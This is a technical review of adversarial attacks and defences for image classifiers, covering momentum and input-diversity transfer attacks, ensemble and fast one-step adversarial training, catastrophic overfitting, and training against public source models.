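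*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) justifies the defence with the 2016 argument for black-box safety, applied within a single network. An iterative attack fits its perturbation closely to the exact input, so moving the image slightly should make the perturbation less effective. In a test with only four possible positions, iterative perturbations computed for one position transferred poorly to the others. One-step perturbations transferred well between positions, but they failed against a network with ensemble training, the other part of the defence.

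This protection depends on the attacker ignoring the random step. The strongest attack the team tried that accounted for this step optimised the perturbation over a small set of fixed patterns. It left an Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy on the images it had originally classified correctly. The team called an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues then carried one out by maximising the average loss over the distribution of random resizings and paddings. They report that it bypassed the defence, and they found that the team's own attack had overfitted to its few fixed patterns.

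Tramèr and colleagues observe that the defences incorporating ensemble adversarial training held up better in the worst case than the winner, with Moraes's 53.6% as the best example. But the winner also used ensemble-trained networks, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate defences with ensemble training from those without it. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the winning entry averaged the class scores of four networks, two of them ensemble-trained. Each had its own denoiser, a network that predicts the perturbation and subtracts it from the image. The team trained the denoisers on 14 kinds of attack, mostly iterative attacks on several networks at once, at 16 levels.

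The denoiser's loss resembles the distance term in cascade training. It compares the classifier's internal features on the clean image x with those on the denoised image x̂:

loss = ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁

Here training changes the denoiser but not the classifier f. The released network on its own fell to 1.9%, so ensemble training alone cannot explain the better worst-case scores either. Random changes to the image made perturbations computed on the public weights less effective, and contestants could not prepare for changes that other teams kept secret.

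### Momentum

TsAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won both attack tracks as well as the defence track. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* explains its attack. I-FGSM follows the current gradient at every step, and so can end at a peak of the loss that exists only in the source network. The momentum attack instead follows a running sum of the gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

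xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The running sum of gradients starts at zero. Each gradient is divided by its ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so that one large gradient doesn't dominate. The step size α is the budget divided by the number of steps. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous sum is kept at each step. With μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM. Transfer was best at about μ = 1, where every past gradient counts equally.

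Suppose an image has two pixels, the budget is 16 levels, and each attack takes four steps of 4 levels. The first pixel's gradient has the same sign at every step, while the second pixel's gradient alternates in sign. For simplicity, both attacks have the same gradients.

| Step | Normalised gradient | Running sum, μ = 1 | Change so far, I-FGSM | Change so far, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
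| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | (1.3, 0.1) | (8, 0) | (8, 8) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | (1.9, 0.5) | (12, 4) | (12, 12) |
| 4 | (0.7, −0.3) | (2.6, 0.2) | (16, 0) | (16, 16) |

I-FGSM moves the second pixel back and forth and returns it to its starting value, while the momentum attack changes both pixels by the full amount allowed. The paper mentions the greater overall length of perturbations built from steadier directions as a second possible reason for better transfer, but it does not separate this effect from that of avoiding peaks specific to one network. Its experiments show that successive steps point in more similar directions with momentum than without. As the number of steps grows, I-FGSM's transfer rate gradually falls while the momentum attack's stays high.

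The attack also combines several source networks by averaging their logits (the class scores before the softmax). With Inception v3 as the target and three other undefended networks as sources, averaging logits fooled the target on 87.9% of images, compared with 83.3% for averaging probabilities and 81.9% for averaging losses.

The tests used 1,000 images that all seven networks classify correctly, with a perturbation budget of 16 levels. The table gives the share of these images that the target misclassified after the attack.

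| Target | Source | FGSM | I-FGSM | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4, undefended | Inception v3 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3, undefended | three undefended networks | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v3, ensemble training, two sources | Inception v3 | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception v3, ensemble training, two sources | the six other networks | 15.4% | 18.6% | 37.6% |
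| Inception v3, ensemble training, three sources | the six other networks | 15.0% | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training | Inception v3 | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training | the six other networks | 6.4% | 9.9% | 23.3% |

With one undefended source model, the momentum attack succeeds about twice as often as I-FGSM against the ensemble-trained networks but still fails on most images. Using six source models more than doubles its success rate again.

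Comparing these rates with the original holdout tests requires excluding the images that a network misclassifies even without an attack. The worst of the 20 transfer attacks by Tramèr's team raised the error of the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 from 20.2% to 27.0%, so it fooled the network on about 8.5% of the images the network had classified correctly. The corresponding figures for the two Inception v3 networks are about 14% with two sources and 12% with three. Momentum with six sources roughly tripled all three rates. The real increase may be larger, since images that seven networks all classify correctly are probably easier than average.

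However, two of the six sources were themselves ensemble-trained. In the cascade experiments, defended networks were often the best sources for attacks on other defended networks, so some of the gain may come from the choice of sources rather than momentum.

An appendix reports attacks that limit the perturbation's overall length instead of the largest change to a pixel value. The limit equals the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 16 levels, but the attacker may spread the change unevenly. Under this limit, the momentum attack with six sources succeeded on 59.8%, 66.5% and 56.4% of images for the three ensemble-trained networks, in the order of the table. Higher rates are expected because this limit allows every perturbation that the usual one allows, and many more.

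### Random changes to the input

Members of the second-placed defence team turned their random resizing and padding into an attack. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, reasoned that an iterative attack overfits to its source network much as a classifier overfits to its training images. Classifiers overfit less when training crops, resizes or rotates the images at random, so the attack does something similar at each step:

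xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, T(xₜ), y)))

With probability p, the function T resizes the image to a random side length between 299 and 329 pixels and pads it to 330 × 330; otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. The perturbation must then raise the loss at many sizes and positions, so it cannot depend on the exact alignment of pixels. The attack transfers best when p is 1 but is then weaker against the source network, so Xie and his co-authors used 0.5. Adding momentum only requires computing the gradient in the running sum at T(xₜ) instead of xₜ.

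The attack resembles the one Athalye's team used against random resizing, but it uses one random draw per step instead of averaging over many, and it is designed to produce examples that transfer to other models.

The next table gives the attacks' success rates on the ensemble-trained networks at a budget of 15 levels, for 5,000 images that all the tested networks classify correctly. All the attacks used an undefended 152-layer ResNet v2 as their source, the best of the four tried.

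| Attack | Inception v3, two sources | Inception v3, three sources | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.4% | 11.0% | 6.0% |
| I-FGSM | 5.4% | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| Random inputs | 13.0% | 11.1% | 6.9% |
| Momentum | 18.2% | 15.2% | 9.0% |
| Random inputs and momentum | 35.2% | 29.4% | 19.0% |

On the first network, random inputs add 7.6 points to I-FGSM and momentum adds 12.8, but together they add 29.8. The combined attack nearly matches the momentum attack with six sources, although it uses only one source and a slightly smaller budget. That source was undefended, so attackers don't need other defended networks to fool the released ones.

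Xie and colleagues also tested the combined attack against the competition's top defences and official baselines. It succeeded on 73.0% of images on average, 6.6 percentage points more than the winning attack of 2017.

Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, had used a similar idea in the competition. His non-targeted attack, which aims for any wrong label, starts with a small random step, as R+FGSM does, then takes iterative steps on several networks at once while randomly shifting, tilting and stretching the image. In the competition report by Kurakin and colleagues, he gives success rates on networks he had not used to build the attack, with pixel changes of up to 16 levels. The rates were 91.7% on an undefended Inception v4, and 62.8% and 58.1% on the Inception v3 networks with two and three training sources.

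These rates are well above the momentum attack's on the same two networks, but the tests are not equivalent. Huang's seven sources included the one-step trained Inception v3 and the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2. He required only that the ordinary Inception v3 classify his test images correctly, so his rates may include images that the targets misclassify without any attack.

### Smoothing the gradient over shifted images

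*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) starts from the regions of an image that a network relies on for its prediction. A perturbation that fits the source network's regions too closely may miss those of a defended target. The attack therefore looks for one perturbation that works on many shifted copies of the image:

maximise Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · L(θ, shiftᵢⱼ(x′), y)

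Here shiftᵢⱼ moves the image by i pixels along one axis and j along the other, and the weights wᵢⱼ usually favour small shifts. Computing this directly would be slow, because shifts of up to seven pixels either way give 15 × 15 = 225 copies, each needing its own gradient at every step.

The shortcut is to assume that a small shift hardly changes the gradient, apart from moving it along with the image. The weighted sum of gradients then equals a single gradient, taken at the unshifted image and blurred with a fixed kernel W that contains the weights. The one-step version is

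x′ = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

where ∗ stands for convolution, which replaces each entry with a weighted average of its neighbours. Any attack that uses a gradient can blur it in this way at almost no extra cost.

For a single row of five pixels, suppose the gradient is (4, −1, 3, −1, 2) and the kernel is (¼, ½, ¼). The second entry becomes ¼ · 4 + ½ · (−1) + ¼ · 3 = 1.25. With zeros beyond the ends of the row, the whole blurred gradient is (1.75, 1.25, 1, 0.75, 0.75). FGSM would darken the second and fourth pixels and brighten the rest, while the blurred version brightens all five. The blurred perturbation is smoother and depends less on exact pixel positions. It is weaker on the source network because it moves the second and fourth pixels against their gradients.

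The strongest version combines the blurred gradient with random inputs. Its adversarial images, generated on four undefended source networks, fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average. This average can hide large differences between defences, as the competition scores did, but a figure of 82% means that most of the eight failed on most images.

### The 2016 argument and the bound

The 2016 finding that iterative attacks transfer poorly still holds when the source is a single network: I-FGSM does worse than FGSM in both the momentum and the random-input experiments. It was wrong to treat this as a property of iterative attacks in general, because when the source is three undefended networks, even plain I-FGSM succeeds more often than FGSM, by 72.1% to 45.7% on Inception v3.

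The later attacks support the 2016 team's suggestion that iterative attacks overfit to their source network, because standard remedies for overfitting in training also improved transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* compares finding an adversarial example to training a model, with the source networks as the training data and transfer as good performance on new data.

These findings also make the original tests of ensemble training less reliable, because the 20 transfer attacks included none of these newer iterative kinds. In notes from 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that the strongest transfer attack they knew of reduced their best network's accuracy to 22% at 16 levels, compared with 73.0% under the worst of the 20 original attacks. The new attack, by Wu and colleagues, exploits the skip connections of a residual network, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged.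 Every ImageNet network in the original comparison had an error of at least 78% under this attack. Tramèr's team maintain that ensemble training still improves robustness to these attacks, but they now consider it superseded by multi-step training.

Their revised abstract also softens its claim from "strong robustness" to black-box attacks to "stronger robustness".

These results are consistent with the bound from domain adaptation, which allows a large error under a much stronger attack. The best network's error was 26.0% under white-box Step-LL, one of the attacks used in training, and about 78% under the 2020 attack. For the bound to hold, its right-hand side must therefore be at least about 0.5. A defender can't tell how much stronger a new attack is until it exists, and can then measure the error directly.

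### Old networks as test targets

Later papers continued to raise the success rates. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) tested attacks on seven networks, using four undefended ones as sources. An existing combination of momentum and input transformations succeeded on 91.3%, 90.1% and 86.6% of images against the three networks that were not sources. These three are probably the ensemble-trained networks, since the momentum and random-input tests also used four undefended networks and those three. The paper's own method averaged more than 98.6%, which the paper describes as essentially white-box performance. If that average covers all seven networks, the three non-source networks must average at least 96.7%, even if every attack on the sources succeeded.

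Momentum remains a starting point for new attacks. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) builds on it and on a variant with Nesterov momentum, and repeats the explanation that momentum stabilises the direction of the steps.

Rates this high make it hard to compare attacks and are little evidence about current defences. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) object that researchers mostly test black-box attacks, both transferred and query-based, against weak defences, and seldom against more robust models such as those on the RobustBench leaderboard. They argue that earlier conclusions about transferability do not hold against stronger models, and that benchmarks therefore contradict each other.

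This objection is strongest for the ensemble-trained networks. They have adversarial examples near almost every image, so a transfer attack only has to find directions that the source and target share. A PGD-trained network has far fewer such examples at the budgets it was trained for. Because so many papers use the same old targets, they are still useful for directly comparing attacks from different years, provided that the budgets, source networks and test images match.

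Using a single budget is a further limitation. The competition combined four budgets into one score, and most of the later transfer tests used only a budget of 15 or 16 levels, so neither approach can show whether a defence that fails at 16 levels still protects against transferred perturbations of 4 levels. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, instead compared attacks and defences with two kinds of robustness curve. A follow-up, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), explains that the curves allow a fair comparison of models at different noise levels.

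## One-step training revived with random starts and reused perturbations

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues added a random step to the one-step attack used in training, but their MNIST network kept only 18.0% accuracy under PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, changed the random step and trained networks that withstood white-box PGD far better, using a fraction of the computation of PGD training. Later work found that this fix fails at larger perturbation budgets, where training still ends in the degenerate minimum that Tramèr's team had described.

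### A start anywhere in the box

Wong and colleagues began with a puzzle about free adversarial training. It also takes single steps of full size, yet its networks resist PGD. It starts each attack from the perturbation left over from the previous one, so they suspected that any non-zero start would help. Their method processes each mini-batch in four steps:

1. Change every pixel value by its own random amount between −ε and ε.
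2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the changed images.
3. Move each pixel value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip the total change to ε.
4. Update the weights on the resulting images.

One-step training takes two gradient passes per image, compared with eight for seven-step PGD training. The next table shows results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8 levels, tested against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

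| Training | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from the previous mini-batch's perturbation | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Free adversarial training | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
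| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

The perturbations from the previous mini-batch were computed for different images, so they are not adversarial for the new ones. They still work almost as well as random starts, which supports the idea that any non-zero start helps.

In the table, where both methods use the same network, PGD training is 4.6 points more accurate under attack than Wong and colleagues' method but takes nearly six times as long. Wong and colleagues describe their method as just as effective as PGD training, and it does match the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, although that figure is for a different network.

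Most of the headline time saving came from changes other than the one-step method. The team used a learning rate that rises and then falls once during training, and did much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. With these techniques, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes, compared with about 83 hours for the original code and its larger network. The one-step method took 6.3 minutes, making it less than three times as fast as PGD training.

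On ImageNet, the method trained a 50-layer residual network in 12 hours on four GPUs. Accuracy under PGD was 43.4% at a budget of 2 levels and 30.2% at 4 levels, about the same as free adversarial training reached in 52 hours. These budgets are far below the 16 levels used in the 2016 and 2017 tests, and may not have required the random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained the same architecture with plain FGSM and reached 42.1% and 30.6%, slightly more than they got with a random start.

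The best evidence that the robustness is real comes from MNIST. For two small networks, Wong's team used an exact method that determines whether any successful perturbation exists, so gradient masking could not inflate the result. At a budget of 0.1, the method verified that no successful perturbation existed for 96.8% of images after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. The method was too slow at the training budget of 0.3, where the networks' accuracy under PGD attack was 88.8% and 89.9%.

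### Differences from the 2017 random step

The 2017 version splits the budget equally between the random step and the gradient step, so each pixel value ends either at the edge of the box or back where it began. With the uniform start and a full step, a value that starts at an offset of −0.6ε and has a positive gradient ends at 0.4ε, while one that starts at 0.3ε goes past the edge and is clipped to ε. Half of the values end at the edge, and the rest end at varying distances from the original.

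Wong and colleagues tested both changes separately on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 and ten training runs for each version. The third column below is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, assuming that the random start is unrelated to the gradient and ignoring clipping to the valid range.

| Random start | Gradient step | Typical change, share of budget | Robust accuracy, mean and standard deviation |
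|---|---|---|---|
| +0.15 or −0.15 (2017) | 0.15 | 71% | 34.6% ± 36.1 |
| +0.15 or −0.15 | 0.30 | 79% | 26.5% ± 32.5 |
| Uniform, −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.15 | 66% | 72.9% ± 10.4 |
| Uniform, −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.30 | 82% | 86.2% ± 0.8 |

The uniform start produced most of the improvement. The full step did not help on its own but added 13 points when combined with the uniform start. A standard deviation of 36 points means some runs of the 2017 version became fairly robust while others failed completely. The 18.0% reported in 2017 is well within that range, so it may have been partly bad luck.

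Wong and colleagues propose diversity of the training perturbations as the explanation. They argue that a network trained on changes of 0 and ±ε becomes robust only at those values, so an attacker can succeed with values in between. Training with a step of 16 levels from a random start fails for the same reason, because the step moves every pixel value to the edge of the allowed box. In support, they found that PGD perturbations of failed networks lay further inside the box than those of robust networks.

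Andriushchenko and Flammarion changed PGD training so that every final perturbation lay at a corner of the box, where each pixel value changes by the maximum allowed amount. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so a network can become robust without training on smaller changes.

They argue instead that a random start helps by making perturbations shorter, since a single gradient predicts the loss better over short distances. From a random start, a step of 10 levels gives a typical change of about 7 levels. Plain FGSM with a step of 7 and no randomness did just as well, reaching 45.4% compared with 45.6% for the random start, and 36.4% for plain FGSM with a step of 8. (All three figures use early stopping.)

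However, length cannot explain the MNIST results, because the 2017 version makes shorter changes than the best version in the table but is much less robust. Both explanations therefore seem incomplete.

### What happens during catastrophic overfitting

Wong's team gave the name catastrophic overfitting to the failure behind the zeros in the CIFAR-10 table. The network first becomes moderately robust, then loses all resistance to PGD within an epoch or two. In one run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed, with plain FGSM at 8 levels, this happened around epoch 23:

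| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. Before the collapse, PGD never raised the average loss more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so one step raised the loss nearly as much as many steps did. After it, the gradients at nearby points were almost perpendicular.

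The collapse ends in the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described in 2017. They examined finished networks, so they did not see that a network could first be robust for many epochs. The collapse does not always happen. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training works about as well as other methods at budgets of up to 6 levels. A random start with the recommended step extends this range to 9 levels, but at 10 levels robust accuracy is again 0%.

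When the network overfits to the attack, its PGD accuracy falls to zero even on the training images, whereas ordinary overfitting leaves performance on those images intact. This makes the collapse easy to detect. Wong and colleagues run five steps of PGD on one training mini-batch after each epoch and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. With early stopping, plain FGSM training reached 38.9% robust accuracy but only 71.1% clean accuracy, because the run ended before the network had finished learning.

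The check for collapse must use a strong enough attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) found that accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% after the model had collapsed, while ten-step PGD revealed the collapse.

### Penalising misaligned gradients

To keep one step accurate, Andriushchenko and Flammarion add a penalty for misalignment, called GradAlign, to the training loss:

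λ · E[ 1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) ]

Here η is a random point in the box, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (on CIFAR-10, 0.2 at 8 levels and 2.0 at 16). In the two-pixel example used to introduce the attacks, the gradient points along (0.3, 0.1) at the clean image and along (0.14, −0.06) at (102, 102). Their cosine is 0.75, so the penalty for this pair is 0.25λ. The penalty does not depend on the length of the gradients, so the network cannot reduce it just by flattening the loss.

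A one-layer network with four filters showed how misalignment can arise. After the network collapsed, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Small random changes to the image switched many of this filter's units on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting the filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The pair could not find individual filters responsible for misalignment in deep networks.

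They also proved that a wide one-layer network with random starting weights has an expected alignment of at least 0.5. Their 18-layer network started at 0.85, which helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs without early stopping.

| Training | Clean, 8 levels | PGD, 8 levels | Clean, 16 levels | PGD, 16 levels |
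|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| PGD, two steps | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| PGD, ten steps | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

GradAlign prevents the collapse at both budgets. Two-step PGD training fails to prevent it at 16 levels. However, GradAlign training takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training because its gradient requires differentiating through another gradient.

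### Stronger noise without clipping

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, avoid the collapse without this extra computation. Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as a change to the training image instead of as part of the attack:

x′ = x + η, with each entry of η between −2ε and 2ε

x″ = x′ + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))

The method does not clip the result to the box around x, so at a budget of 8 levels, a pixel value can change by up to 24 levels in training. Clipping would undo part of the gradient step wherever the noise is large, leaving a perturbation closer to pure noise.

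The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

| Budget in levels | FGSM | GradAlign | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54.0% | 54.0% | 53.9% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 44.1% | 44.4% |
| 12 | 0.0% | 28.7% | 30.5% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 18.4% | 19.0% |

N-FGSM matches or slightly exceeds GradAlign with a third of the compute. It also counts against the idea that shorter perturbations prevent collapse. If noise and gradient are unrelated, its typical perturbation is about 1.5ε, 50% larger than that of FGSM. The benefit seems to come from the noise itself, since lengthening the gradient step without adding noise still led to collapse. But training on noise alone gave no significant robustness against larger attacks. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss around images stayed smooth with strong noise, much as it does with GradAlign, but they did not establish why.

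Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reached a similar method in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* by simplifying GradAlign. They first aligned class scores instead of gradients, then found that they could drop the alignment and keep only the noise on the image.

The amount of noise sometimes needs adjusting. For example, a wider network needed noise of up to 4ε at a budget of 16 levels. Results on ImageNet are less settled than those on CIFAR-10. At 6 levels, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw training with a random start collapse to 0.1% while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. De Jorge's team saw the reverse, with 16.5% for the random start and 0.1% for plain FGSM. N-FGSM reached 17.1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their ImageNet runs because of the computation required, and the two teams used different training settings, so either result may depend on chance or on those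 settings.

### Perturbations from earlier in the same run

Random starts change where the network computes its gradient. Another approach is closer to ensemble and cascade training because it takes perturbations from other weights, in this case the network's own from earlier in training.

*Gray-box Adversarial Training* criticises ensemble training for requiring several trained networks before the main training. Each additional source network requires more computation, which is why the original experiments used so few. According to the paper, this is also why their perturbations were not very diverse. The criticism is fair when a developer has to train the source networks, but suitable ones were already public for ImageNet.

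The gray-box method saves a copy of the network each time the training loss falls by another 0.2, until the loss drops below 0.5. If the loss starts at 4.6, as it does when a network gives 100 classes equal probability, this yields at most about 20 copies. Each mini-batch then contains clean images, FGSM images from the current network and FGSM images from one saved copy. The method rotates through the copies, using each for a quarter of an epoch.

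The saved copies, like the source network in cascade training, have already had some adversarial training, started from the same weights as the network being trained, and no longer change. The method differs from cascade training in that it uses one-step perturbations and needs no separate training run.

The paper tests networks with FGSM perturbations from copies saved throughout training and reports the lowest accuracy. These are its figures for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs:

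| Training | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 70.0% | 62.3% | 44.0% | 18.6% |
| Ensemble, best of three | 65.7% | 56.1% | 37.4% | 16.0% |
| Gray-box | 70.8% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 67.4% |

The test exposes a weakness of one-step training, since perturbations from early copies of the network did much more damage than those from the finished network. But it strongly favours the gray-box method, which trains on this same kind of perturbation. Accuracy also rises between 8 and 16 levels, which is a common sign that the attack is missing effective perturbations. All the tests use one-step attacks, so they provide no evidence of robustness to PGD.

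In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), Zheng and colleagues found that perturbations transfer very well between networks from neighbouring epochs. Their method, ATTA, therefore stores each image's perturbation and continues from it in the next epoch instead of starting again from the original image.

Suppose the budget is 8 levels and the attack takes one step of 2 levels per epoch. If it started from the clean image each time, it would never change a pixel value by more than 2 levels. Continuing from the previous epoch's perturbation lets it reach the full 8 levels in the fourth epoch, still with only one attack gradient per image per epoch. The network's weights change between epochs, so the attack works only if the old perturbation still raises the updated network's loss. If training crops or flips images at random, the stored perturbation also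 has to be cropped or flipped to match.

ATTA amounts to a cascade with one network per epoch. Unlike in the original cascade, the last attack step always uses the current network, which keeps the perturbation up to date. The ATTA paper reports robustness similar to that of the leading methods with much less training time. According to *SORA*, methods from 2022 and 2023 apply the same idea to one-step training by starting FGSM from perturbations from earlier in the run.

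### Causes proposed in 2025 and 2026

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an early sign of the collapse, in which a few training perturbations begin to lower the loss instead of raising it while the network is still robust. It proposes a penalty that discourages such perturbations, with negligible overhead.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost nearly all the features that several classes share. It calls this loss an underlying mechanism, but the measurements compare networks before and after the collapse, so the loss could equally be a consequence.

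*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger pattern. The one-step perturbation would be the trigger. This fits the jump in FGSM accuracy from 43.5% to 86.7% and resembles label leaking.

Pan studied the weights instead, saving them every 100 updates during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout. Each new set of weights makes up 0.05% of the average when it is added, so after 100 updates about 95% of the average still comes from before the collapse.

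Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their averaged values to their collapsed ones. Along this line, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but robust accuracy lost between 69% and 77% of its value. In one-step training, the loss therefore does little to correct the weights once they drift in this direction.

The proposed remedy measures PGD accuracy on validation images after each epoch and resets the weights to their average if accuracy has dropped too far. It does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well. Pan combines the resets with a loss that pulls together the class scores of clean and adversarial images, as the cascade's distance term does. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none did with them.

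### The remaining gap to PGD training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that, at 8 levels on CIFAR-10, networks trained with a random start keep 42.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and those trained with GradAlign keep 44.5%. RobustBench lists 44.0% for the much wider PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. One-step training has therefore caught up with the original PGD result, but PGD training has improved too. In the controlled comparison above, which tested with 50-step PGD, networks trained with ten-step PGD were 2.5 points more accurate than those trained with GradAlign at 8 levels and 4.4 points more accurate at 16.

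The gap at 16 levels is harder to judge because 50-step PGD overestimates robustness there. N-FGSM kept 27.7% accuracy against that attack but only 19.0% against AutoAttack. De Jorge and colleagues also found that the advantage of ten-step PGD training grows with the budget.

Pan's method has the smallest gap at 8 levels. Under AutoAttack, it reaches 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, it scores 0.25 points above a multi-step reference method with about half the computation. Part of that gain may come from the additional loss terms, which a multi-step method could also use. When de Jorge's team added another method's penalty to N-FGSM, for instance, accuracy under 50-step PGD rose from 48.1% to 51.8%.

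The best RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 remain well ahead, but they use much larger networks than the 18-layer ones in these experiments, so the difference does not measure how much robustness is lost by single-step training.

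## Training against attacks from publicly available models

PGD training protects a network even when the attacker has its weights, but it lowers clean accuracy, and many operators never release their weights. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) returns to training on perturbations from other, fixed networks, as ensemble and cascade training do, but aims only to stop transfer attacks computed on models that anyone can download.

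### The attacker

Their threat model gives the attacker these powers and limits:

- The attacker has full access to every public model for the same task and can run any known attack on it.
- The attacker cannot train or fine-tune a network, for lack of data, skill or money.
- The attacker can submit one or more perturbed images to the target, but not the long series of queries that a query-based attack needs.

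This attacker is weaker than the one Tramèr and colleagues considered in 2017, who could train a local copy of the defended network. The limit on queries suits tasks such as authentication, where a failed attempt may expose the attacker at once. The limit on training suits tasks with private data, but not CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, which the team used for its tests, because anyone can download those datasets and train a source model.

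### The game between attacker and defender

The attacker chooses a source model and an attack algorithm, so *s* source models and *a* algorithms give *s*·*a* possible attacks. In the simple version of the game, the defender trains one network against each attack and then chooses which network to use. The defender wants high accuracy on the attacked images, and the attacker wants low accuracy.

As an invented example, suppose there are two attacks, and each network has 95% accuracy against the attack it trained on and 50% against the other. If the defender always uses the first network, the attacker chooses the second attack and accuracy is 50%. If the defender uses each network for a random half of the images, accuracy averages 72.5% against either attack. If the attacker also uses each attack half the time, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so these strategies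 form an equilibrium. Linear programming finds the equilibrium for larger tables. With four public models and PGD as the only algorithm, Sitawarin and colleagues calculated an accuracy of 73.0%.

The defender can do better by training one network on a mixture of attacks:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(θ, xᵢ, y) ]

Here xᵢ is the version of image x that attack i produces, and πᵢ is the probability that the defender assigns to that attack. As with the fixed sources in ensemble training, the perturbed images do not depend on θ. With equal probabilities for the same four attacks, a single network reached 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% accuracy against them. No efficient method is known for finding the equilibrium of this version, so the team compared several ways of setting the probabilities:

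- use all the attacks at every update, with equal weight
- draw one attack at random for each update
- use only the attacks that currently cause the highest loss
- weight each attack by a running average of its loss or error rate

On CIFAR-10, all the methods had between 86.1% and 88.9% accuracy under the worst transfer attack, and drawing one attack at random gave 88.6%. On ImageNet, the range was wider, from 57.3% to 63.0%, and weighting by loss worked best.

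### Choosing the source models

Training against every public model would take a lot of computation. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the way a source model was trained matters most, and sorted public models into four groups: ordinary training, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit, adversarial training with an ℓ₂ limit, and training for robustness to image corruptions such as noise. They then chose one source from each group:

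1. Take the most robust public model from each of the three robust groups, and any model from the ordinary group.
2. Train a network on perturbations from these sources.
3. Test it on perturbations from every public model.
4. If another model in a group does more damage than the chosen one, swap the two.

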